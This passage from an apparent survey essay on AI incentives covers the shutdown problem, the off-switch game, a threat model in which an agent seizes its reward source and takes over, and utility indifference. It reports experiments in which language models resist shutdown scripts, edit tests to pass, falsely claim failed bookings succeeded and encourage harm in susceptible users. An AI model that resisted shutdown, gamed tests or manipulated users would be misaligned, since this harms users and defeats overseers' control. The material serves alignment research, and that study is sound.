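An aversion that covers every method can still be too weak. If it is worth 50 facts to the agent, it outweighs leverage of 0.001 as long as the stakes are below 50,000 facts. The stakes may stay below that level throughout training. If the agent later finds an opportunity to discover 200,000 facts, the same leverage is worth 200 facts, and the aversion no longer stops the agent from using it.

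Making agents impatient would lower the stakes, but Thornley notes that any increase in impatience makes them less useful. He leaves open whether humans can ensure that interfering with the button always makes an agent give up more than it is willing to. This is easier when the agent's leverage is slight. For the agent with a discount factor of 0.999, losing two steps' work is enough to deter interference at leverage of 0.001, whereas at leverage of 0.01 it takes about ten. But the loss has to be large enough on every channel, and some channels, such as the choice between two equally good wordings of a report, can be used without losing anything.

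### When the stakes change sign

An agent that does better by letting people switch it off has no reason to resist, however much influence it has. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes such a robot, which aims to maximize a person's utility but is unsure what that person wants. It can immediately take an action worth $U_a$ to the person, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

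A rational person switches the robot off exactly when $U_a$ is negative, so a robot that waits never goes through with a harmful action and still benefits from good ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and that it is strictly better if the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) works through an example from Stuart Russell, one of the inventors of the off-switch game. A robot called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, Alice approves with probability 0.6, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18.

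The usual incentive formula gives the same answer if we apply it separately to each thing Alice might want. Disabling the off switch matters only when Alice would refuse, which has probability 0.4, and in those cases the booking is worth −20 on average. The incentive to disable the switch is therefore

$$0.4 \times (-20) = -8.$$

Multiplying Rob's average leverage over the booking, 0.4, by the average stakes, 10, gives +4, which has the wrong sign. This product leaves out the covariance between leverage and stakes, which is −12 because Rob's interference makes a difference only when the booking is bad. Adding it gives the correct value, −8. If the switch instead tripped at random four times in ten, the covariance would be zero and Rob would gain 4 on average by disabling it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly contrast a person who switches the robot off for a reason with a bolt of lightning.

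The incentive is also negative when the influence is slight. If Rob could lower the chance that Alice's refusal takes effect by only 0.001, Rob would lose 0.008 on average by doing so, and so would not use that influence even if it took no effort.

People make mistakes, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues extend the game to allow for them. Suppose the robot's belief about $U_a$ follows a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$ and a positive mean $\mu$, so that its best guess is to act. Let $\pi(U_a)$ be the probability that the person lets the action go ahead. For a normal distribution, $E[U_a\,\pi(U_a)] = \mu\,E[\pi] + \sigma^2 E[\pi']$, where $\pi'$ measures how strongly the person's decision responds to the action's value. Subtracting $\mu$, the value of acting at once, gives the gain from waiting:

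$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, E[\pi'] - \mu\,\big(1 - E[\pi]\big).$$

The first term is what the robot gains because the person's decisions track the action's value. The second is what it would lose if the person switched it off at random. A self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery school has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler's decisions are little evidence of whether it is driving well. The car should therefore not offer the toddler an off switch.

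Greater uncertainty strengthens a robot's incentive to wait, but in simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot that was less certain than its evidence warranted was less useful to the person. The loss grew with the number of actions the robot had to choose from.

### Misleading answers and private information

Small errors can turn the sign back again. Neth considers a more confident Rob, who thinks the hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to Alice. Booking without asking is worth 40, and asking is worth $0.9 \times 45 = 40.5$. Now suppose Alice's answer is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, perhaps because Rob mishears her or because she is not honest with herself. Asking is then worth

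$$0.9(1 - \varepsilon)(45) + 0.1\,\varepsilon\,(-5) = 40.5 - 41\varepsilon,$$

which falls below 40 once $\varepsilon$ exceeds about 1.2 per cent. For any error rate above zero, a sufficiently confident Rob would rather not ask.

With an error rate of 2 per cent, Rob gains 0.32 by preventing Alice's answer from taking effect. If Rob could lower the chance of it taking effect by only 0.001, it would gain 0.00032. But if the stakes were a million times higher and the odds were the same, that small influence would gain it 320. Neth borrows a high-stakes example from Russell, in which a plan to stop climate change permanently turns the sky orange. If Rob is confident in the plan, it may go ahead without asking.

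The original game was meant to make deference safe even if designers could not specify human preferences correctly. Once Alice can give misleading answers, Rob's deference depends on its initial beliefs about those preferences, and Neth expects those beliefs to be just as hard to specify. Rob may also not value the information. An agent whose decision theory gives extra weight to the worst case can prefer not to learn something that might mislead it. Even an agent that maximizes expected utility can rationally refuse free information if it thinks it might revise its beliefs incorrectly. An advanced agent would have reason to think this, because revising beliefs exactly by the rules of probability is computationally intractable in general.

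Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, leave the person fully rational but let each side have information that the other lacks. In their example, a person wants to delete some files and knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The AI knows whether the deletion code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

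| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always waits, the person should allow the code only on version 2.0, which gives an average of 1. The two do better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The average is then $(3 - 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 1.75$. The AI has exactly the same goal as the person but still bypasses the off switch half the time, because it privately knows when the code is legacy, and running legacy code is beneficial on average.

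Garber and colleagues show that giving the person more information, or the AI less, can make the best joint strategy involve less deference to the person. Adding a limited means of communication can have the same effect. These results are surprising because the AI can always defer without loss if the person knows everything it knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything the person knows.

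### A shutdown request as evidence

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that Thornley's First Theorem leaves out what an agent learns when someone asks it to stop. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than not, but drops it when told to. An agent could likewise prefer in general to keep running, but prefer to shut down once asked.

Thorstad adds a step to the shutdown-influencing state in which a person may ask the agent to shut down before it acts. A request is a credible sign that something will go badly wrong if the agent continues. Suppose continuing is worth 100 if all goes well and −10,000 if it leads to catastrophe, and shutting down is worth 0. If the agent puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1 per cent, continuing is worth about 90. If a request raises its estimate to 2 per cent, continuing is worth −102. The agent prefers to shut down once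 its estimate exceeds about 1 per cent. The First Theorem still holds, but it now implies that the agent will choose Cause.

A request also matters in itself to an agent that cares about respecting people's wishes. Such an agent will not be indifferent between resisting and complying after a request, so it violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation without any special training. Thorstad grants that it may be hard to build agents that always do what we want. But an agent that causes an existential catastrophe after an emphatic warning is a much more extreme case, and Thorstad thinks Thornley's results do not show that such agents are likely.

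The objection is weak for an agent whose objective does not include the harm that worries its operators. Such an agent learns from a request mainly that they are more likely to press the button. If the request raises that probability from 5 to 90 per cent, the agent has far more shutdown risk to remove and may gain leverage. Thorstad acknowledges that defenders of the shutdown problem could assume agents of this kind, but asks them to state and support the assumption. A request for a routine shutdown, for an upgrade or to save money, is also not evidence of danger. Thorstad's argument is against using the theorems to support fears of existential catastrophe, and it leaves the incentive to avoid routine shutdowns largely intact.

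An agent can also try to make a shutdown request less likely before anyone makes one. If it cares about the problems its operators would be warning it of, making a request less likely would deprive it of useful information, as in the off-switch game. If it doesn't care about them, the early attempt is as attractive as the First Theorem implies.

### Experiments on language models

Researchers have tested whether language models accept shutdown, but mostly without separating how much influence the model has, how much is at stake and what the model would give up by using its influence. The most prominent test is *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026). As Thorstad describes it, the researchers gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script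 to shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

An instruction to comply with shutdown lowered the rate of resistance to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When the researchers made clear that the instruction applied even if shutdown interfered with the task, Grok 4 still resisted 67 per cent of the time. Telling it that the instruction took priority over everything else lowered the rate to 2 per cent. Each of these changes gave a model that values following instructions more reason not to resist, without changing its power over the script or the amount of work at stake.

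In separate work on an earlier version of this test, Google DeepMind's interpretability team told three leading models that compliance came first and explained how to comply. The models stopped resisting entirely, even when the team told them they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system, which would have raised the stakes for any model that valued its own survival. The models also always complied when the shutdown request came after they had finished the task. These results suggest that the resistance came mostly from the models trying to finish their assigned task, but they don't rule out a weaker preference for survival that clear instructions could outweigh.

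In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven newer models far more widely. They inserted shutdown requests into recordings of agents at work and asked each model to respond. The recordings came from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) and Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks), and from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions with coding agents. They used 50 tasks or sessions from each source, six kinds of request and ten insertion points, for a total of 63,000 tests across the seven models. Models could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from an authorized operator.

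Models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat. The highest rate was 11.7 per cent, for Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench, while GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 were at or below 0.3 per cent on all three. Some responses stated that the task came first or was nearly finished. On SWE-chat, 61 per cent of the failures, or a little under 1 per cent of all responses, came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine.

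In separate runs without the signature check, Fable 5's rate on Terminal-Bench rose from 0 to 23 per cent, and Qwen's rose to 47.5 per cent. This fits Thorstad's point about evidence, since a request is informative only if the agent believes it comes from someone with a reason to stop it. But a model that complies readily is also easy to fool. When the researchers hid fake shutdown requests in files and query results, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases and Qwen in none.

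The point at which a request arrives is at best a rough measure of the stakes. An agent that wants to finish has a better chance of doing so near the end, and on SWE-bench failures rose from 0.3 per cent in the first tenth of the recording to 1.2 per cent in the last, with more responses mentioning that the work was nearly complete. But on Terminal-Bench the failure rate peaked near the middle and then fell, partly because models less often found late requests suspicious, and on SWE-chat there was no clear trend. Leverage did not vary at all, because the tests began once a request had arrived. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that persuaded its operator never to send a request would count as fully compliant.

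One experiment varied the stakes while holding fixed the number of points a model had to give up to avoid a penalty. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) asked eight models to pick 1, 2 or 3, receive that many points, and score as high as possible. In five versions, picking 3 also brought a penalty, such as shutdown, deletion or more human oversight, rated from 0 to 10 in intensity. A sixth version offered free time for picking 2. In the shutdown version, a model could always avoid the penalty by giving up one point, whatever the rating, so it had full control over whether the penalty occurred.

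An agent that weighs gains against losses should pick 3 at low ratings and switch at some threshold. The rating had a statistically significant effect on choices in 23 of the 48 combinations of model and version, and the estimated switching point fell within the scale in 15. The researchers judged only five to show coherent trade-offs and found no detectable trade-off in 26. They also compared a final round with a game of several rounds, where staying on should matter more, and the results did not match what a purely strategic agent would do. Because the penalties were hypothetical and the models answered with a single digit, the results are weak evidence about how the same models would act during real work.

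None of these experiments varied leverage. Biyani and colleagues suggest giving agents some influence over whether and when an operator sends a shutdown request. The points game would be even easier to adapt, by making the penalty for picking 3 uncertain and varying its probability. An agent that multiplies leverage by stakes would give up the point to avoid a certain shutdown that it valued at −1, or a 1 per cent chance of one that it valued at −100. An agent that responded only to the severity of shutdown, or only to its likelihood, would change its choice at different combinations of probability and severity.

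## Slight influence over reward and over the people who give it

An agent that stays switched on may still have some influence over its reward. A program, a sensor or a person has to produce that reward, and an agent that can affect any of them may be able to raise its score without doing its task better. If it expects to receive reward for a long time, even slight influence over the process could be worth a lot to it.

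### The reward-provision argument

In *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would probably seize control of whatever produces its reward, with catastrophic results for people. Their main example is a magic box that correctly displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as reward.

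Cohen explains the argument's six premises in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. The agent must first form hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would. All its experience so far fits both the hypothesis that its reward is the number on the box and the hypothesis that its reward is the number the camera records. The agent must also plan rationally under uncertainty, which includes running a test if it would gain more from the answer than it would lose by testing. And it must not start with an overwhelming bias towards the box. A chess program probably would have such a bias, because "winning brings reward" is a far simpler hypothesis than one about a computer on Earth that evaluates chess games.

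The next premise is that the agent loses little by running a test. It could hold a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward would match the number on the paper, so it would reject the hypothesis about the box and start to maximize the number the camera sees. Cohen thinks a brilliant agent could usually find an experiment with little downside.

Cohen expects people to shut down an agent they catch tampering, so a small intervention would be a poor way to maximize reward over the long term. The last two premises are therefore that an agent with enough options can probably find a way to take over the world, and that a sufficiently advanced agent would beat people in any contest it is possible to win.

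Developers could try to teach the agent that what the camera sees does not determine reward. They might cover the box with paper during training and press a button to signal that the reward is invalid. Cohen replies that a slightly amended camera hypothesis would still fit this training, in which reward is whatever the camera sees unless someone presses the button.

Whether a test is cheap enough depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose the agent earns 0.9 per step by doing its task, and would earn 1 per step by controlling the camera if the camera is what counts. Finding out costs it 1 unit of reward. If it gives the camera hypothesis a probability of $q$ and has $n$ steps left, the test is worthwhile when

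$$0.1\,q\,n > 1.$$

At a probability of 1 per cent, this takes more than 1,000 steps. With only five steps left, controlling the camera could gain the agent at most 0.5, so no test would be worth running. Cohen agrees that a sufficiently short-sighted agent would not behave as the argument predicts, because an experiment takes up a larger share of the time the agent cares about.

### When further protection stops paying

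Once the agent controls the camera, it still has to keep the camera safe. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter write that "more energy can always be employed" to reduce the risk of damage from asteroids, cosmic rays or people. The agent would therefore compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth.

In the interview, Cohen imagines an agent that can raise its probability of getting the maximum reward for the next million years from $1-10^{-6}$ to $1-10^{-7}$, which is leverage of 0.0000009. If the agent can receive up to 1 unit of reward a day and values every day equally, its stakes are about 365 million units and it gains about 330. With a discount factor of 0.99999 per day, its stakes are at most 100,000 units and it gains less than 0.1.

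Even the less patient agent would take the extra protection if it gave up nothing for it. The agent in the argument may well give up nothing, because it already receives the maximum reward and has no other use for spare energy. Cohen remarks that people feel using energy is bad, but that it is unclear how anyone would build this into an agent. If the agent gives up nothing, the threshold leverage is zero. A limit on reward and diminishing returns do not stop such an agent, because every further reduction in risk is still a gain.

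Diminishing returns limit how much an agent protects its reward if protection uses up some of that reward. Suppose the risk of losing everything is $0.01\,e^{-x/10}$ when the agent uses $x$ units of reward on protection. It should stop once the next unit would use up more reward than it is expected to save.

| Stakes | Reward given up per unit of protection | Protection bought | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
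| 100,000 | 1 | 46 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100 million | 1 | 115 | 1 in 10 million |
| 100,000 | 0.000001 | 184 | 1 in 10 billion |
| Any above zero | 0 | All available | As low as possible |

When returns diminish this fast, raising the stakes a thousandfold multiplies the amount of protection the agent uses by only 2.5. If the risk instead falls as $0.01/(1+x)$, the same rise in stakes increases it from about 31 units to 999. So the agent may use a great deal of protection even at a positive cost, depending on how quickly the returns diminish.

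Protection might also go wrong. Cohen notes that an agent that is at least $1-10^{-10}$ sure of maximum reward forever has a reason not to do things that no one has done before, such as taking apart its own computer. It has at most a 1 in 10 billion risk left to remove, so it should reject any protective project with a greater chance of losing it everything.

The same reasoning applies to taking over the world. If the agent already expects 95 per cent of the maximum reward and a failed takeover would leave it with nothing, it should try only if its chance of success is above 95 per cent. As with the threat of shutdown, higher stakes don't change this threshold. The argument therefore depends heavily on the premise that a sufficiently advanced agent would succeed.

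### Reward as a goal and reward as a training signal

All of this assumes that the agent pursues reward. In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner objects that reward mainly strengthens the computations that led to it. Rewarding a robot for putting away trash may make it better at recognising and seeking trash without giving it any goal that involves reward. Such a robot would have no incentive to influence what its camera records.

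Cohen replies that a system is unlikely to maximize reward far better than any person could unless it is trying to. An agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games has to work out what each one requires. It can do this only by treating something it observes, such as the score on the screen, as evidence about its goal. It could then interfere with that observation, whether or not we call it reward. The reply is strongest for agents that have to discover new goals as they work. Cohen accepts that training could produce a system that does well at some narrow tasks without reasoning this way.

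People may be a counterexample, since natural selection favoured those who left more descendants but few people make that their aim. Cohen answers that evolution is slow and responds only to what has happened. It has not had time to adapt people to sperm banks, for example, whereas a training algorithm with a good model of the world could prepare an agent for situations that have not yet occurred.

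The difference between reward as a goal and reward as a training signal matters especially for weak channels. Detecting the progress report's effect on the chance of a project extension, for example, would take a very large number of trials. If the extension already accounts for most of the variation in reward, raising the stakes would not help much, because it would increase the random variation by the same factor as the benefit. Trial-and-error training could therefore easily miss the channel. But an agent that had reward as a goal and understood how the committee worked could calculate that the report was worthwhile and write it at the first opportunity.

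Language models have since become known for cheating on coding tests, and some people took this as evidence against Turner. In a later essay, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner replies that a model games the task's specification when it copies the expected answers into its code, but this does not show that it wants reward for its own sake. When Anthropic tried to lead a model gradually towards rewriting its own reward function, the model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

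Turner does withdraw the 2022 essay's argument that a system would form its goals early in training, before it knew anything about reward. A language model already understands the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about it from the start.

A model could also pursue something close to reward. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* uses the term fitness-seeking for motives that centre on performing well in training and evaluation. The risk depends on which of these motives a model has. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that an AI that cares only about the return on a single action may be less likely to attempt a takeover than one that cares about a whole episode, even though the two typically behave the same.

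The best evidence that some models respond to what they think earns reward comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Apollo Research and OpenAI. The researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented documents that implied opposite things about what its grader rewards, then gave both copies a task in which they had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and finishing the work. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. A late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9 per cent if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent.

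These results are harder to reconcile with Turner's view than copied test answers are, because the task stayed the same and only the model's beliefs about the grader and the developers changed. They don't show whether the model valued the grader's approval in itself or as a means to something else, and Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both as reward-seeking. The documents changed which choice the grader would reward, but not the size of the reward or the model's chance of receiving it.

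### Incentives that training can hide

A training method can also determine whether a system acts on an incentive. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) say an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance, and revealed if the system would learn the behaviour given enough capacity and training. An incentive that is present but not revealed is hidden.

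In the first of two very simple tests, a system predicts two random numbers that each average zero, and its error is the squared distance from the right answers. Predicting 0 for both gives the lowest expected error on the current step. But if the system predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other stops varying at the next step. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current expected error and removes the other number's variance from the next one, so it lowers the total if that variance is above 0.25.

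In the second test, an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. If it cooperates, it gives up some reward now and gets more in the next round. The researchers set the agent's discount factor to zero, so it was supposed to defect every time.

Systems that used ordinary learning methods generally passed, because each adjustment depended only on the current step's error or reward. When Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, learners often failed, even though the error or reward they were supposed to optimize hadn't changed. This method trains several learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. It compares learners after many steps, so it favours those whose earlier actions made later steps easier. Q-learning also sometimes failed.

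This is a practical case of Carey's difficulty about what counts as the agent. The next step's error is part of the agent's utility if we count the procedure that selects among learners as part of the agent, but not if we count only the step-by-step adjustment.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a content recommender. It changed users' interests earlier, faster and by more with population-based training than without it. They tried to hide the incentive again by moving each learner between copies of its environment, so that it would not benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in the two simple tests but not in the recommender.

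### Manipulating only susceptible users

An AI system may also be able to influence the people who rate its work. In another post from the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, Ward, Everitt and colleagues point out that a person has to observe the system's behaviour before rating it. A causal path therefore runs from the behaviour through the person to the feedback, even in a single exchange. An AI assistant that warns of mistakes and manipulation may make the person harder to deceive, but the path remains, and the system now has an incentive to deceive the assistant too.

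Average leverage is a poor guide to this incentive. Suppose manipulation gains the system 10 units of reward with 2 per cent of users and loses 1 with everyone else. If it manipulates everyone, its average result per user is

$$0.02 \times 10 - 0.98 \times 1 = -0.78.$$

If it manipulates only the 2 per cent, the average is $0.02 \times 10 = 0.2$. Someone who measured the average effect of manipulation across all users would conclude that the system has a reason to avoid it, which is true only if the system cannot tell its users apart. The definition of an instrumental control incentive avoids this mistake because it depends on what the agent observes. In a conversation with someone the system knows to be susceptible, manipulation is worth 10, however rare such people are.

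The system doesn't have to identify these users with certainty. Manipulating a user increases its reward on average once the chance that the user is susceptible exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent. When 2 per cent of users are susceptible, a single cue raises the chance above that threshold if it is more than 4.9 times as common among susceptible users as among others. If only 0.2 per cent were susceptible, the cue would have to be about 50 times as common.

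### Training on user feedback

Language models can learn this pattern from feedback alone, as Williams, Carroll and colleagues found in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. The researchers repeatedly retrained the model to make highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The conversations lasted one or two turns and covered therapy-like chats, travel and other bookings, advice about risky actions, and political questions.

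When every simulated user gave exploitable feedback, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In the booking conversations, for example, the booking tool failed, and users tended to give negative feedback if the model admitted this. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the user might not want to travel after all.

Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users exploitable. Even when these were 2 per cent of users, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while responding appropriately to nearly everyone else. It told the two groups apart using cues in the users' background descriptions, and the result held even when the exploitable users were not described as gullible. The effect showed little sign of weakening at smaller percentages.

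This kind of influence is rare but strong, so training can find it much more easily than a tiny change in the odds across all conversations. The susceptible users consistently gave better feedback for harmful encouragement, and the model could learn to associate that feedback with the cues that came before it.

The researchers had limited success in preventing the behaviour. Adding safety examples to the training data did little in the therapy conversations, even when they made up to 75 per cent of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task it replaced lies to users with attempts to discourage them from booking, which are harder to detect. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also did not reveal the problem. When 2 per cent of the therapy users were exploitable, the trained model scored about the same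 as the original.

These models were small by current standards and their users were simulated, though the researchers saw similar changes in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. They expected paid raters to be harder to target, because a model usually has no information about the individual who will rate its answer. The 2026 results of Højmark and colleagues suggest that this lack of information gives only limited protection, because the late version of o3 acted on its beliefs about its grader's general preferences and didn't need information about a particular person.

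### Whether cheating follows the payoff

A model that maximized expected reward would cheat whenever cheating brought more reward on average than honest work. Experiments from 2026 give mixed evidence that models behave this way. Cheating mostly tracked the reward for it when researchers changed rewards during training, but much less when they only told a model that more was at stake.

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained models on a game of combining numbers to reach a target. A model earned a reward of 1 if its answer passed a test, but it could also edit the test or the problem. For a Qwen model that had already seen examples of cheating, they deducted 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75 from the reward whenever it cheated successfully. All three penalties kept cheating below 20 per cent, and larger ones reduced it more. The training also carried over to HumanEval, a separate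 programming benchmark, where larger penalties reduced the share of passing solutions that cheated from 38 to 15 per cent.

These effects are in the direction that expected reward predicts. But under all three penalties, a successful cheat still earned more reward than a failure. A model that cared only about reward and knew which problems it could not solve would therefore keep cheating on those problems.

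The payoff also doesn't explain which models started to cheat. When Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models directly on the game, only two learned to cheat, although all eight had the same opportunity and reward. They then trained models on about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model before training them on the game. About 1.2 per cent of the examples happened to contain cheating, and the Qwen model ended up cheating more than 96 per cent of the time. When they removed those examples and repeated the process, cheating stayed near zero and the model solved about 78 per cent of problems honestly. The examples probably mattered so much because training can reinforce cheating only if a model sometimes tries it.

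Better detection has a similar effect to larger penalties. *hacktrace* (2026) compares penalties based on different detectors of cheating in code. 5.6 per cent of passing attempts involved cheating when the detector relied on the words in the finished files, compared with 2.2 per cent when the paper's own detector was used. The model also passed more tests honestly with the paper's detector.

Someone still needs a reason to look for cheating. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) mathematically models an AI that solves problems and another that audits it, each responding to its own rewards. If the auditor gains no more from catching a bad answer than it loses by auditing, the two can settle into a state where the solver cheats and nobody checks. Honest work without audits is stable only if cheating brings the solver no extra benefit, because an unaudited solver has nothing to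 lose by cheating.

Task difficulty gives another indirect test, because cheating adds more to the chance of success when a task is harder to complete honestly. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports that cheating generally rose with difficulty across five models playing text-based games, as this reasoning predicts. But prompts that put the models under stress had only a marginal effect.

Threats and warnings also had little reliable effect in a study of coding agents. For *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) wrote 20 programming tasks in which one test contradicted the instructions, so no honest solution could pass every test. GPT-5.6, Qwen and DeepSeek models cheated in 86, 69 and 65 per cent of attempts, while two Claude models never did. The researchers varied whether the model was threatened with shutdown and whether it was told that a human auditor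 would review every change to its files. Neither effect remained statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. But when they added a sentence saying that the instructions took priority over the tests, none of the seven models they tried cheated in 280 attempts. The added sentence told the models what counted as doing the task correctly, without changing the odds of passing or the chance of detection.

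A message from another agent can also change behaviour without changing the rewards. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), DeepSeek cheated 78 per cent of the time when its peer was silent, 98 per cent after a message from a cheating peer and 45 per cent after one from an honest peer. In all three conditions, the Claude models never cheated, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini cheated nearly every time. A small change in the payoff would probably not visibly change how often models like Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini cheat.

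Preferences that researchers infer from a model's choices may not show how much it has at stake either. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) describes an experiment that tried to get better essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations from models by offering them outcomes they appeared to prefer. Work done for a preferred outcome won 48.6 per cent of comparisons with work done under a plain baseline prompt, no better than chance. A larger gap between the utilities of two outcomes did not lead to better work for the preferred one. Multiplying those utilities by a model's leverage would therefore have predicted its effort poorly.

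## Designs that set the stakes to zero

Better security lowers an agent's leverage over its off switch, and monitoring increases what the agent loses by tampering with it, but large enough stakes can outweigh both. Some designs therefore try to remove the stakes. If the agent gains nothing from a variable having one value rather than another, the net incentive $LS - C$ is just $-C$, however much leverage the agent has. Losing anything by using the channel, even a second of computing time, is then enough to make the agent leave it alone. But zero stakes are no protection if the agent loses nothing by using the channel or happens to get some small benefit from it.

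### Compensating the agent for shutdown

Under utility indifference, an idea that Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010, the agent receives a payment in utility whenever it shuts down, equal to what it expects to lose. If running on is worth $U$ to the agent and shutting down is worth $P$, the correcting term is $\theta = U - P$, and the stakes become

$$U - (P + \theta) = 0.$$

An agent that expects 10,000 units from its remaining work and nothing after shutdown would receive 10,000 units when it is shut down. If it expected 20,000 from its work, it would receive 20,000.

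In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) describe several methods of this kind. Some aim to let rewards depend on an event without giving the agent a motive to change its probability. Others make an agent act as if an event could never happen, or as if it did not expect a coming change in its reward function. Designers can use these methods without fully understanding what the agent's reward implies.

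The payment doesn't have to be exact if the channel is weak. If it is too low by $\delta$, the stakes are $\delta$, and the agent interferes only if $L\delta > C$. With leverage $L = 0.001$ and cost $C = 1$, the payment of 10,000 could be up to 1,000 too low before the agent would interfere. An agent with complete control over its shutdown would interfere if the payment were more than 1 too low. If the payment is too high, the agent has a reason to cause its own shutdown.

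### A slight cost or a slight benefit

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) tests utility indifference in a game between an AI system and a human operator. A safe course of action is worth 1 to the operator, and a risky one is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. One time in ten, the system has a sign error in its reward function and values the −50 outcome at +54, so it takes the risky course whatever the operator recommends. This lowers the operator's average payoff by 2.5, which is more than the operator can gain in the remaining cases.

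A shutdown command that the system is hard-coded to obey solves the problem if the system can't take a detour on which the command doesn't work. The operator recommends the safe course and shuts the system down if it takes the risky one, which gives the operator an average payoff of 0.9. When such a detour exists, the outcome under utility indifference depends on how the detour affects the system's reward, because a system that reaches the point where the command works expects the same reward whether it shuts down or continues. If the detour slightly lowers its reward, the system stays on the normal route and the operator can stop it. If the detour slightly raises its reward, the system takes it, and no strategy gives the operator a positive average payoff.

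Carey considers a slight benefit just as realistic as a slight cost, because the system might find another use for the button's parts or computing resources. The system's choice depends only on whether the button is worth more to it intact or as parts, so the −50 outcome for the operator has no effect on the choice. The same problem arises if the system can remove the mechanism that shuts it down, or build other agents without one.

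A larger reward for shutting down doesn't solve this. If the reward is large enough, the system shuts down even when its reward function is correct, and the operator gains nothing. The reward could instead match what the system would expect to receive if it avoided shutdown, including any benefit from the detour. The system would then be indifferent between shutting down and continuing, and its choice would often be undefined. If it broke ties by deferring to the operator, it would defer whenever its actions could affect the chance of shutdown, which Carey thinks would defeat the purpose of giving it autonomy.

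*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) addresses part of this problem with a safety layer that counteracts an agent's incentive to resist changes to its goals. Holtman proves that the layer works in a large set of "non-hostile" universes, where the agent also has an incentive to protect key parts of the layer. In a hostile universe, outside forces may be strong enough to break the layer.

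### Neutrality between shorter and longer runs

The theorems on shutdown assume that an agent either prefers one outcome to another or finds them exactly equal. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents that don't satisfy this assumption. They would have preferences between runs of the same length, but none between runs of different lengths, however good or bad those runs are.

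Here, an agent prefers one option to another if it reliably chooses it, and has no preference if it chooses between them at random. Thornley illustrates this with an ice cream customer who chooses at random between pistachio and mint, and between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always chooses mint with chips over plain mint. No set of utilities fits this pattern, because pistachio would need the same utility as both mint flavours, whose utilities differ.

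Thornley's main example is an agent that cares only about making paperclips and has to decide whether to resist shutdown. Resisting uses up resources that would have made one paperclip in the first step, but makes it more likely that the agent will run for a second step and make two more.

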